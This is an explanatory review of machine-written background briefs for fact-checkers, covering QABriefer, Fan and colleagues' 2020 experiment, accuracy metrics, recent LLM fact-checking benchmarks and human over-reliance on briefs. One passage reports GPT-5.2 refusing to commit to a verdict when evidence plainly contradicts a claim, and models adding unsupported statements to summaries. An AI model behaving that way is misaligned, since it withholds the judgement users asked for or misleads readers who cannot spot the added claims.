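# AI-generated background briefs for human fact-checkers: effects on accuracy and time, and the risk of over-reliance

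## Who checks facts and how accuracy and time are measured

Fact-checking means establishing whether a public claim is true and publishing a verdict with reasons. It began inside journalism and became a separate practice over the past twenty years; organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes in the United States and Full Fact in Britain now do it full time. A background brief is material about a claim that a machine has gathered or written for a person to read before or while judging it. Some briefs consist of passages copied from existing documents, while others contain summaries, questions with answers, or an argument for a particular verdict. People who build briefs hope to make checkers faster and more accurate, but checkers may believe a brief that is wrong.

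Interest in briefs comes largely from a shortage of people. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025), an interview study with ten professionals, reports 439 independent fact-checking projects in 111 countries as of May 2024. PolitiFact has about 20 to 25 journalists and editors, according to the journalism site iMEdD Lab. Full Fact published a little over 750 fact checks and related pieces in 2025, according to its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025). Money is also short. In the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) survey, *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 76% of organisations described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis, and the share of revenue from Meta's fact-checking programme fell from 45.5% to 34.3% in a year.

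### From claim to published verdict

Snopes and PolitiFact both checked the claim that members of the US Congress voted in 2022 to give themselves a 21% pay raise. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) uses this claim as an example of how two organisations can interpret the same facts differently.

Fact-checking starts with choosing a claim. *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022) describes how fact-checkers watch social media and take tips from the public, then pitch a claim to their editors. Experiments nearly always skip this step and give participants a claim.

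Then the checker works out what the claim means. "Pay" could mean a member's salary or the budget for the member's office. *Turning Computers into Fact-Checkers* (Adair and Yang, 2014) lists clarifying vague statements first among the research tasks that make each check take hours.

Fact-checkers usually start their search for sources with other people's work. One interviewed for *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023) looks first for an earlier check of the same claim. PolitiFact advises starting with the claimant's evidence and then going to earlier checks, which point to documents and experts. Professionals then look for primary sources, which for the pay claim would be the spending bill and the record of congressional salaries. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed avoids citing news articles because "media will provide interpretation".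 If no document settles the matter, the checker contacts officials or academics. Someone has to read all the sources found, and the relevant lines may be a very small part of a spending bill.

The facts in this case were not in dispute: salaries had not changed since 2009, and the 2022 bill had increased office budgets. Snopes rated the claim False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because of the office budgets. More reading would not have settled which rating was right, since the question was how much weight to give the claim's element of truth. Many organisations make that decision jointly. One Polish organisation in the interviews publishes an article only when the whole team agrees. Full Fact's *From deepfakes to conspiracy theories* describes how the checker then writes up the evidence so that a reader can retrace it, and how colleagues review the logic and sources before publication.

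A brief can shorten the middle steps of this process, which are understanding the claim, finding sources and reading them. A person still weighs the sources and gives the verdict. Fact-checkers already prepare something similar by hand. Full Fact's *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation* describes how more than a dozen fact-checkers and volunteers built a shared file of earlier claims, verdicts and sources for live checking during an election campaign. The file had reached 22,785 words by polling day.

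The brief and the fact-checker do not divide the work cleanly. Automated systems tend to draw on Wikipedia and news articles, as Warren and colleagues point out, so a professional who insists on primary sources still has to find them. Choosing which passages to show also involves weighing the evidence. A brief on the pay claim that left out the office budgets would push its reader towards a verdict of False.

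### Professionals, paid workers and volunteers

Professional fact-checkers investigate claims and publish their findings under their organisation's name. They are hard to recruit for research. Warren and colleagues advertised through professional mailing lists, social media and an international conference, received more than 200 spurious replies and 31 genuine ones, and completed ten interviews. Tests of machine explanations have therefore relied almost entirely on lay people, mostly in a few Western countries.

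Researchers recruit many of these lay people as paid workers through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Their task is very different from the process above. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, paid workers $1.50 to judge 11 political statements and fill in a questionnaire. They set the payment to meet at least the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, which implies that they expected the whole task to take no more than about 12 minutes, or roughly a minute per statement. Workers had to supply a web address as evidence for each judgement. They cited Wikipedia and YouTube most often, and nobody went past the first page of search results.

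Some volunteer checkers are recruited for a single study, such as the graduate students in Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020), *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, the first experiment on briefs. Far more write for Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach notes to posts. A contributor classes a post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading" and adds an explanation with links. Other contributors rate the note, and an algorithm uses the ratings to decide whether readers see it. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, counted more than 3.1 million notes by October 2026. In *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023), contributors' majority verdicts matched those of users who cite professional fact-checks on 80.2% of the posts that both groups had covered, though agreement was much higher on misleading posts than on accurate ones.

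Fan and colleagues illustrate how professional fact-checkers differ from other people with a claim about how many people bought a product. A professional checks the year, asks how the figure counts shop and online sales, and breaks it down by country. A volunteer is likely to search, find a total and trust it. Because of this difference, Fan and colleagues did not claim that their briefs would help professionals, and results from paid workers need further evidence before they can be applied to a newsroom.

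### Baseline figures

Researchers most often quote a range of 15 minutes to one day for a professional to check a claim, which Fan and colleagues took from a 2015 paper by Hassan and colleagues. An interviewee named Wilkinson, discussing Full Fact's software with the journalism institute Poynter (2022), said a check could take 15 minutes or two weeks, depending on how easily the data could be found. Both are rough ranges, not averages of timed checks.

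Fan and colleagues wrote that paid workers with a search engine were about 58% accurate, citing the 2020 experiment by Roitero and colleagues. That experiment reported its results mainly as correlations and agreement statistics, and Fan and colleagues did not say which verdict scale the 58% refers to.

*Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (Roitero, Wright and colleagues, 2025) provides a more recent baseline. Paid workers saw a list of web pages laid out like search results, could open the full pages, and rated statements on PolitiFact's six-level scale. Individual workers picked the same level as PolitiFact 31% of the time, and the majority vote of five workers did so 42% of the time.

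### How the scale changes the score

Experiments usually measure accuracy as agreement with a professional fact-checker's verdict. Researchers take claims that an organisation such as PolitiFact has already rated, remove fact-checking sites from the search results so that participants can't copy the answer, and count how often participants give the same rating.

What counts as a good score depends on how many ratings there are to choose from. On a scale with *k* levels, a person who picks at random is right 1/*k* of the time. That is 50% for true/false, 33% with a middle option, and about 17% on PolitiFact's scale, which runs from Pants on Fire through False, Mostly False, Half True and Mostly True to True. One crude way to compare results across scales is to ask how far a score has moved from chance towards perfection:

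(accuracy − chance) ÷ (100% − chance)

| Accuracy | Scale | Chance level | Distance covered from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | true/false | 50% | 16% |
| 58% | three levels | 33% | 37% |
| 31% | six levels | 17% | 17% |
| 42% | six levels | 17% | 30% |

Scoring 58% on a true/false task is about as good as scoring 31% on a six-level task, so the drop from 58% in 2020 to 31% in 2025 is not evidence that paid workers got worse.

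Accuracy scores also depend on the mix of true and false claims in the test. Most claims that professionals choose to check turn out to be false. Lee and colleagues found that only about 11% of PolitiFact's articles, and 29% of those at Snopes, ended in True or Mostly True. If participants were asked whether each claim in a random sample from PolitiFact was at least mostly true, someone who always answered "no" would score about 89%. Both experiments by Roitero and colleagues avoided this imbalance by drawing 20 PolitiFact statements from each of the six rating levels.

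Plain accuracy also doesn't measure how far a wrong rating is from the right one. If PolitiFact rates a statement Mostly True, then True and Pants on Fire count as equally wrong. Some researchers therefore also report the average distance from the professional rating, which was 1.27 levels for individual workers in the 2025 experiment. In the 2020 experiment, average ratings from ten workers hardly distinguished Pants on Fire from False, but the groups separated clearly when the researchers merged the six levels into two. Taken together, paid workers can tell true statements from false ones fairly well, but they do much worse in the middle of the scale.

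### Professionals disagree too

A score of 100% would mean matching one organisation's verdict every time, which other professional fact-checkers don't do. Lee and colleagues compared 749 claims that Snopes had checked with matching claims at PolitiFact and found identical ratings for 69.6%. Merging False with Mostly False, and True with Mostly True, raised the figure only to 74.2%.

Lee and colleagues went through the 228 mismatches by hand and found that most were harmless and one was an outright contradiction. In 98 cases the rating systems differed, since Snopes has labels such as Scam and Satire. In 59 the two organisations had focused on different aspects, as with the congressional pay raise, and in 57 the claims were similar but not the same. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, had found less reassuring results for PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker,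 which agreed fairly well on outright truths and falsehoods but less in the ambiguous range. When a preliminary version of that study appeared, Poynter (2017) conceded that assigning a rating is "an editorial, not a scientific, method".

Agreement is lower still when researchers hire professionals to rate social media posts. An early version of *@Grok Is This True?*, a study by Renault and colleagues of people asking chatbots on X to check posts, put agreement between human fact-checkers at 64.0% on 100 posts. The later figure, which Wack and Warren cite, is 59.3% among three professionals on 188 posts. One possible reason Snopes and PolitiFact agree more often is that organisations read each other's checks before publishing their own, so their verdicts are not fully independent.

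This limits how high accuracy scores can be expected to go in practice. A participant who matches the professional verdict 65% of the time may agree with it about as often as a second professional would, if the rating scale and claims are comparable.

### Measuring time and improvement

Fan and colleagues measured the time from when the task loaded to when the participant submitted a verdict and a written explanation. Other experiments use much the same method. The measured time includes reading, searching and any breaks, but not choosing the claim, waiting for an expert to call back, or editing. A brief that halves this time will therefore not halve the total time a newsroom needs.

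Accuracy gains can be reported in percentage points or as relative increases, and the two are easy to confuse. A rise from 50% to 55% is a gain of 5 percentage points, or a relative increase of 10%. Changes in time are usually reported as relative changes, so a drop from 10 minutes to 8 is a 20% reduction.

An accuracy score or checking time means little without a comparison group that checks the same claims using ordinary search and no brief. People with a search engine already get many claims right, and some sets of claims are easier than others. A group that scores 70% with briefs might have scored the same with search alone. Fan and colleagues gave their comparison group only a search bar and gave the other participants the same search bar plus a brief.

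### Over-reliance, under-reliance and complementarity

An average gain in accuracy can hide what happens when the machine is wrong. Suppose a checker working alone, with ordinary search, judges 70 of 100 true/false claims correctly, and a machine judges 80 correctly. When she sees the machine's verdicts before deciding, she accepts 74 of the 80 correct ones and overrules 4 of the 20 incorrect ones, so she gets 78 right. She rejects correct machine output 6 times, which is under-reliance, and accepts incorrect output 16 times, which is over-reliance. Over-reliance can also occur with a brief that gives no verdict, if the checker believes a false answer or a misleading summary in it.

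Her total is 74 + 4 = 78, which is 8 points better than she scored alone but 2 points below the machine's own score of 80. Comparing only her scores with and without the machine would miss this shortfall. Complementarity means that the person and the machine together are more accurate than either alone, so this pair does not achieve it. If she had caught 8 of the machine's 20 errors instead of 4, with everything else unchanged, the pair would have scored 82.

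## How a machine writes a background brief

In 2016 PolitiFact checked a claim that the University of Wisconsin-Madison basically invented Social Security, the US state pension system, and that President Franklin Roosevelt got the idea there. Fan and colleagues use this claim to show three kinds of brief.

### Three briefs on one claim

A passage brief is a single passage copied from Wikipedia. A program called Dense Passage Retriever turns the claim and every Wikipedia passage into lists of numbers that represent their content, then ranks the passages by how well they match the claim. The brief shows the top passage, up to 500 tokens (a few hundred words). For the Social Security claim, the passage describes how Francis Townsend popularised the idea of a federal pension in 1933 and how people argued over who should pay for it. The part that Fan and colleagues print doesn't mention Wisconsin.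 They also tried passages from the wider web, but the results were poor for most claims because a single passage seldom covers everything in a claim.

An entity brief gives broader background. A second program, BLINK, finds the people, places and things that the claim names and links each one to its Wikipedia page. The brief then shows the first paragraph of each page. For this claim, the reader gets a definition of social security and a short biography of Roosevelt. Both are accurate, but neither helps the reader find out where the idea came from.

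The third kind, the QABrief, contains questions and answers about what social security is, when Roosevelt implemented it and who invented it. According to the last answer, Edwin Witte, Arthur Altmeyer and Wilbur Cohen were among the political scientists at Wisconsin-Madison who developed a 1934 proposal for a federal pension plan. The QABrief is the only one of the three briefs with direct evidence for the claim. But it omits Townsend, whose campaign came a year earlier, so a checker who read only the QABrief might accept the word "invented" too easily.

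### QABriefer step by step

Fan and colleagues built a model called QABriefer to write QABriefs. It uses two copies of BART, a language model from 2019 with 406 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained one copy to write questions and the other to write answers. The process has four steps:

1. The question model reads the claim and the name of whoever made it, and writes one question.
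2. It reads the claim, the name and its own earlier questions, and writes the next question. It repeats this until it produces a marker that ends the list.
3. A search engine looks up each question. QABriefer takes the top result as its evidence and gets the text of that page from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.
4. The answer model reads the question and the page, and writes an answer.

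The third step is the weakest. QABriefer doesn't compare several pages or check whether the top one is reliable, so if that page gives a figure for the wrong year, the answer probably will too. Fan and colleagues also trained the answer model on pages that people had picked out as containing the answer, whereas in use it gets a search engine's top result, which may not contain it.

### The training data

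Paid workers produced the training data, which contains 21,168 questions with answers for 6,897 claims, or about three per claim. The claims came from existing collections of fact checks. Workers first read a professional fact-checker's article about the claim, then wrote questions that retraced the fact-checker's steps. They were not allowed to rephrase the claim as a question and were told to avoid yes/no questions. A second group rejected redundant or poor questions, and workers then edited any that were unclear, for instance by adding a year to a question about California's population.

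Other workers searched the web for answers, with fact-checking sites blocked. They copied up to 250 words of any answer they found, or described it in their own words if it was in a graph or picture. If they found nothing, they explained why. Reviewers flagged implausible answers, such as a population of three billion for California, and a second group retried every question the first had left unanswered.

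The gold briefs in Fan and colleagues' experiments come from this dataset. The people who wrote the gold questions had read the finished fact check, so they knew which questions mattered. QABriefer had to predict this from the claim. A gold brief is therefore probably better than one a skilled person could write without seeing the fact check.

Even gold briefs can mislead. One brief concerns a claim that the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, has an "overturned record" close to 80%. One answer in it gives a median reversal rate of around 70% for all the federal circuits. The next gives the Ninth Circuit's own rate as 2.50 cases per thousand, or 0.25%, described as by far the highest in the country. The first figure is probably a share of the cases the Supreme Court agreed to hear, and the second a share of all the cases the Ninth Circuit decided. The brief doesn't explain this, so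 a reader who compared the two numbers would conclude that the Ninth Circuit is hardly ever overturned.

### What the 2020 scores measured

Fan and colleagues scored the questions with BLEU, which measures how many of the word sequences in a machine's text also appear in a human-written version, on a scale from 0 to 100. QABriefer scored 12.8 when given only the claim, 13.2 when given the claim and who had made it, and 13.4 when it generated its questions one at a time.

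For the answers they used F1, which combines two proportions. Precision (*p*) is the share of words in the machine's answer that also appear in the human answer, and recall (*r*) is the share of words in the human answer that the machine's answer contains:

F1 = 2*pr* ÷ (*p* + *r*)

Suppose the machine writes 20 words, the human answer has 40, and they have 10 words in common. Then *p* is 50%, *r* is 25% and F1 is about 33%. QABriefer's average F1 was 32.8, so its answers overlapped with the human ones roughly as much as in this example.

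Both measures penalise a good answer that is worded differently from the reference text. When several workers wrote questions for the same 50 claims, only about half of their questions were close paraphrases of each other, so even a person would not have got a high BLEU score. The scores are now mainly of historical interest. They also don't measure whether the briefs helped anyone. Fan and colleagues tested that separately with paid workers and volunteers.

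### Large language models with live search

Newer systems use general-purpose large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, which can carry out each step from written instructions. The steps are much the same as before: break the claim into parts, search for each part, pick out the relevant passages, reason about them and give a rating. The main difference is that many of them can check the results of a search and search again if they aren't good enough.

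*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a system of this kind that runs on a fairly small model with 4 billion parameters. The system plans its searches, retrieves and summarises web pages, combines the summaries, searches again to fill gaps, and gives a verdict. Its verdicts were 76.4% accurate on AVeriTeC, a widely used set of claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. AVeriTeC has four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting or cherry-picked evidence.

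Professional fact-checking methods can improve such systems. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) turned the news agency AFP's published fact-checking guidelines into instruction files for tasks such as judging a source's credibility and checking whether two sources are independent. An AI agent (a model that chooses its own next action) opened the files it needed at each step. Accuracy on AVeriTeC rose by 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and reached 76.9% with the best one. Most of the gain came from using the guidelines during the search for evidence.

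A system can also reach the right verdict with evidence that is useless to a checker. The 2025 AVeriTeC competition therefore counted a correct verdict only if its evidence was also good enough (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). A language model scored the evidence by comparing it with what human annotators had collected. The winner, described in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), scored only 0.33 and took 54 seconds per claim. The rules limited entrants to freely downloadable models on a single graphics processor and to one minute per claim, so stronger systems existed at the time. The score may also be too harsh, since a system can find good evidence that the annotators missed. But it is more relevant than plain accuracy to anyone who wants a brief. In a later competition on claims that combine text and images, the winner scored 0.5455 under a similar rule, though the two scores are not directly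 comparable (Cao, Deng and colleagues, *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, 2026).

### RealTiCheck

Most of these benchmarks use old claims, for which plenty of evidence is already available. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) built RealTiCheck, described in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, for claims less than a day old, which have little evidence and may not have a published fact-check yet.

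RealTiCheck searches the web for news related to the claim and keeps only relevant documents from mainstream news outlets. A language model does the narrow reading tasks, such as deciding whether an article supports the claim. RealTiCheck then combines the results into a verdict of supported or not supported.

The last step accepts a claim if a set share of the evidence, called the threshold, supports it. If eight articles get through the filters and three of them (37.5%) support the claim, a majority vote would reject it, but a threshold of 25% would accept it. Arya and colleagues were surprised that majority voting often did worse than a threshold. This may be because many articles about an event never mention the specific detail in the claim, and a majority vote would count them against it. A newsroom can raise the threshold to mark fewer false claims as supported, or lower it to miss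 fewer true ones.

On existing benchmarks, RealTiCheck reached a macro-F1 of 0.81. Macro-F1 uses the same formula as the F1 above but counts claims instead of words. For each verdict, precision is the share of claims given that verdict that should have received it, and recall is the share of claims that should have received it that actually did. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all the verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. The mainstream-news filter alone improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, the relevance filter alone by 14.7%, and the two together by 19.1%.

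If ten newspapers reprint the same agency report, a system that counts them as ten sources rather than one will be too confident. These figures don't capture that weakness. Arya and colleagues also compared RealTiCheck with seven professional fact-checkers on new claims, a more realistic test than a benchmark.

### How accurate machine verdicts are now

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims, using PolitiFact's six-level scale, in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. Without outside information, standard models had a macro-F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models that reason at length before answering did little better. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's models did worse with search and almost never cited a page.

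DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles, selected automatically from a database for their similarity to the claim. The best score rose to 0.90, from 0.27 without the summaries, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited by their access to the right information, not by how they reason about it.

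The experiment doesn't really show this, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The top six results included the summary for the claim being tested 98% of the time, so a model could score well by finding that summary and copying the rating. Finding earlier checks is useful, since professionals also begin that way, but it is weak evidence of how a model would handle a new claim. The web search results have a similar problem, because without the summaries, the two GPT search models linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 44% and 46% of their answers.

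*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing models on claims from the first quarter of 2026, after every model's training data ended, and by excluding web pages that appeared after the claim. Many of the claims included images or video. The table gives the models' accuracy in rating claims on a three-level scale (the claim holds up, it doesn't, or there is not enough information).

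| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 45.3% | 59.6% |

Half of the claims were true and half were false, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. The best models score far above that, and far above GPT-4o, the strongest model in many earlier studies. They did slightly worse inside DEFAME, a specialised fact-checking system, than with a plain search tool, so elaborate pipelines may no longer be worth using. Language models wrote most of the true claims by correcting false ones, which could have made them easier to check, but Rothermel and colleagues found no sign of this. All of these models now have successors, so current accuracy is probably higher.

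Results on social media claims are similar. In *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) turned posts and their Community Notes into true/false claims. Grok-4.3 had a macro-F1 of 53.9 out of 100 when it answered directly and 83.8 with web search. The benchmark's labels agreed with a separate check by the researchers only 90.3% of the time, so some of the remaining errors may come from wrong labels.

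### Where the errors come in

Most systems still lose the most accuracy during search. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, replaced the documents that systems had found with ones that human annotators had chosen, and accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. When they gave language models scientific abstracts found by keyword search to check climate claims from social media, the models were less accurate than with no evidence. The language models in these tests date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant pages.

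Finding more pages doesn't necessarily help. In Singh and colleagues' test, Grok-4.3 cited an average of 21.9 pages per claim. When they gave it the links from the relevant Community Note as a starting point, it cited 13.9 and scored about 2 points higher. GPT-5-nano cited only about one page per claim, and the same help led it to cite more and score higher.

Models are now good at answering a single factual question, which was the second half of QABriefer's task. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the top chatbots answered about 95% of questions on the day's news correctly. Summarising is less reliable. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a public ranking from October 2026 in which models summarise a document they are given. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI added unsupported statements at rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1,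 from April 2025. A brief made only of copied passages can't contain this kind of error, though it can still be irrelevant or leave out something important. In a written summary, an unsupported statement looks like all the others, so a reader can't spot it without opening the source.

Some errors come from the verdict itself. *LiveFact* (2026) found that when GPT-5.2 had evidence that plainly contradicted a claim, its main fault was refusing to commit to a verdict. The same fault may explain why GPT-5.2 scored below 50% without search in Rothermel and colleagues' test. The AI judge in *NewsBench* (2026) was much more reliable when it confirmed a claim than when it called one false. But when senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and experts had called true, they found that the judge was right or had a reasonable point in 60% of them. One claim stated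 that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some were still in force.

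## The 2020 experiment with paid workers and volunteers

Fan and colleagues tested whether people who read a brief would check claims more accurately and faster than people who had only a search engine. They ran the test with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and, on a smaller scale, with graduate student volunteers. Fan's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Text Generation with and without Retrieval*, also reports the experiment.

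### The task

The paid workers judged 500 claims that Fan and colleagues had set aside for testing and not used to train QABriefer. Every worker had a search bar that covered the open web except for known fact-checking sites. Some had only the search bar, while others also got a passage brief, an entity brief, a QABrief from QABriefer or a gold brief to read before they started. All five conditions covered the same 500 claims, with one worker per claim in each condition. Fan and colleagues ran the study three times to see how much the results varied, for a total of 7,500 judgements.

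Workers had to decide whether the claim was true, false or in the middle, and write at least 20 words to justify their verdict. They were told to count a mostly true claim as true and a mostly false one as false. Fan and colleagues didn't want the middle option to become the default, so they told workers to choose it only if they couldn't reach a verdict. In practice this is close to a true/false task, so a worker who guessed would score between 33% and 50%, depending on how often they picked the middle.

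Fan and colleagues recruited the students by asking for people interested in the challenge of checking real claims. The students did the same task with 100 claims, using search alone, a generated QABrief or a gold brief. Fan and colleagues left out passage and entity briefs because volunteers were harder to recruit in large numbers.

### What happened to accuracy and time

| | Paid workers | Volunteers |
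|---|---|---|
| Claims | 500, in three trials | 100 |
| Accuracy gain from QABriefs | 10% | 4% |
| Time per claim, search alone | 8.8 minutes | roughly twice as long as paid workers |
| Time saved with a brief | about 1.8 minutes (20%) | about 20% |
| Most accurate condition | gold brief | gold brief |

Among paid workers, gold briefs led to the highest accuracy and generated QABriefs came next. Entity briefs also did better than search alone, but passage briefs did not.

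Workers given a passage brief were no more accurate than workers without one, so extra text alone, perhaps by making workers take the task more seriously, can't explain why other briefs helped. The content of the brief must have mattered. A single Wikipedia passage may have added little because paid workers with a search bar tend to find Wikipedia anyway.

It is more surprising that entity briefs helped, since they seldom contain direct evidence about the claim. Fan suggests that people take a long time to check claims partly because they lack background knowledge. Someone who reads about a bill in Congress may not know even roughly what it contains or who proposed it. An entity brief could help such a person search better.

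Workers' opinions matched these results. They rated QABriefs helpful twice as often as passage briefs, and many referred to the QABrief when they justified their verdicts. Some wrote that they had used it to decide what to search for, as Fan and colleagues had hoped.

### How large the gains were

Fan and colleagues show each group's accuracy in a chart, but they give only the gains in the text and don't state whether "10%" means 10 percentage points or a relative increase of 10%. Suppose paid workers with search alone were 58% accurate, the figure Fan and colleagues quote from earlier research. A gain of 10 percentage points would raise their accuracy to 68%, which is 50 more correct verdicts out of 500. A relative gain of 10% would raise it to about 64%, or 29 more correct verdicts. Researchers who write this way about accuracy usually mean percentage points.

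The difference matters because there may not be much room for improvement. Tech Policy Press' *a modest ox examining two approaches to testing crowdsourced fact checking* describes an experiment in which the benchmark for professional fact-checkers was 72.8%, while randomly selected crowds stayed below 63% under simple rules for combining their answers. The claims and scoring differed from those of Fan and colleagues, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, a brief that added 10 points would close most of a gap that size, and one that added 6 would close less of it.

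It is also unclear which briefs produced the 10% gain. Fan and colleagues credit it to "QABriefs", which could mean the generated briefs, the gold ones or both. If it came from the gold briefs, the gain from QABriefer's briefs was smaller, and only that smaller gain shows how much a machine could help fact-checkers in 2020.

Chance is unlikely to explain the paid workers' result, whichever reading of the 10% is correct. With 1,500 judgements per condition and accuracy near 58%, chance alone would rarely produce a difference between two conditions of more than about 3.5 points, and both readings are well above that. This rough calculation treats all the judgements as independent, which is not quite right because the same claims appear in each trial.

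Fan and colleagues also report only overall accuracy for each condition, without separating true claims from false ones. Most claims that professionals check are false, so a brief that only made workers more suspicious could raise overall accuracy while making them worse at recognising true claims, and the reported figures can't rule this out.

### Why volunteers gained less

Volunteers were more accurate than paid workers in every condition both groups tried, and they spent about twice as long on each claim. Fan argues that this thoroughness probably explains both their higher accuracy and their smaller gain from the briefs. A volunteer who searches for a quarter of an hour will probably find much of what the brief contains, while a paid worker who stops after a few minutes is more likely to learn something from it that they would have missed. The gap between gold and generated briefs was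 also smaller for volunteers, which fits this explanation.

The volunteers' gain may also be due to chance. If one volunteer judged each claim in each condition, a gain of 4 points is four claims out of 100. Even if four verdicts changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way, chance alone would make all four changes go in the same direction one time in eight. Some verdicts probably did change from right to wrong, which would make the evidence weaker still. The volunteer results are therefore consistent with either a small benefit or none.

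Fan and colleagues put the volunteers' time saving at about 20% in the abstract but call it slight in the results section. These descriptions don't necessarily conflict, because they also call the paid workers' drop from 8.8 minutes to about 7 slight, and that is a 20% saving too. If volunteers took about 17 or 18 minutes with search alone, a 20% saving would be around three and a half minutes per claim.

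The students were also unusual volunteers, because they were studying for graduate degrees and had signed up out of interest in the task. They may search better than, for example, most people who write Community Notes. Someone who searches less well might gain more from a brief, or be less likely to notice a mistake in one.

Professional fact-checkers are more thorough than either group, but Fan and colleagues make no claim about them. If accuracy gains shrink as checkers become more thorough, professionals might gain very little. They could still save time, since the briefs saved paid workers and volunteers about the same proportion of time. But two groups are too few to establish a trend, and neither had to meet a newsroom's standards for evidence.

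### The workers who never searched

About 45% of paid workers who had a gold brief read its questions and answers and submitted a verdict without using the search bar. Accuracy was lower without the search bar, and Fan describes skipping the search as overconfidence that can make the fact check less accurate.

Some of the time saved may also come from checking less rather than checking more efficiently, since workers who skip the search can finish sooner. If workers with a gold brief saved 1.8 minutes on average, and the whole saving came from the 45% who didn't search, each of them would have saved about 4 minutes, which is plausible for a task that takes 8.8 minutes. Separate times for workers who searched and workers who didn't would help to settle this.

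The experiment appears to compare workers who chose to search with workers who chose not to, so it doesn't show that the briefs caused errors by discouraging people from searching. Workers who skip the search may be less careful or in more of a hurry, and such workers would probably make more mistakes with or without a brief. The claims may also have differed. Not searching could reduce accuracy by more than the figures suggest if workers skipped the search mainly when a claim looked easy, or by less if they gave up on claims that looked hopeless.

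Workers with gold briefs were also the most accurate group overall, even though nearly half of them didn't search. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose workers with only a search bar score 58%. Among workers with a gold brief, the 55% who search score 73% and the 45% who don't search score 62%, so the group averages about 68%. The gold-brief workers who don't search score 11 points lower than those who do, but still 4 points higher than the workers with only a search bar.

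Skipping the search isn't necessarily over-reliance either, because people wrote the gold briefs and most of the briefs were probably right. A worker who trusts a correct and complete brief saves time without losing accuracy. The same habit could lead the worker to accept a bad brief, but Fan and colleagues did not test this by planting errors in the briefs. To measure the effect of not searching, they could have removed the search bar for a random half of the workers with gold briefs, so that both halves had similar workers and claims.

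A later experiment gives some reason to think that reading evidence someone else has found is not a full substitute for searching for it. In University of Michigan's *Reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers’ misinformation judgments, reduces partisan bias* (2023), some paid workers searched for evidence themselves, while others reviewed links that the first group had collected. Those who searched agreed more closely with journalists, and a panel of 16 or more of them did better than a panel of three journalists. Both approaches reduced disagreement between political sides. The second group reviewed links rather than QABriefs, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy Fan and colleagues' workers lost by not searching.

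### Whether gold briefs give away the verdict

The people who wrote the gold questions had read the professional fact check, so their questions could hint at the verdict. For the claim about congressional pay, one of them might ask, "Did the 2022 bill increase members' office budgets?" A reader can tell from the question alone where the claim is likely to be weak. Someone who had seen only the claim might never think to ask about office budgets.

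Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos later criticised the dataset for a related reason. In *AVeriTeC* (2023), they cite *Varifocal Question Generation for Fact-checking* (2022) for the finding that many of the questions would be impossible to write from the claim alone, because they refer to people or events that only the article mentions. Vlachos had also worked on the 2020 experiment.

The answers could also contain hints, because the search for answers excluded fact-checking sites but not pages published after the claim. A gold brief could therefore have included a news story that reported the result of a fact check. Even a date limit doesn't keep out all late pages. Schlichtkrull and colleagues used one for AVeriTeC, yet *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) found that 419 of the 2,232 answers with a reliable publication date (18.8%) came from pages published after the claim. However,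 late pages don't always reveal the verdict, and workers with only a search bar could have found the same pages. Hints in the questions are therefore the bigger worry, because workers without a brief couldn't see them.

*Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) showed that models trained on a large fact-checking dataset relied on these hints, using evidence that had leaked from existing fact checks. People might do the same with a gold brief, but nobody has tested this on Fan and colleagues' workers.

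Gold briefs can be too helpful in this way and still leave out evidence a checker needs. Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue that Fan and colleagues' questions and answers do not contain enough evidence for a verdict, because they were meant to add context rather than cover the whole check. That would help explain why workers who didn't search were less accurate.

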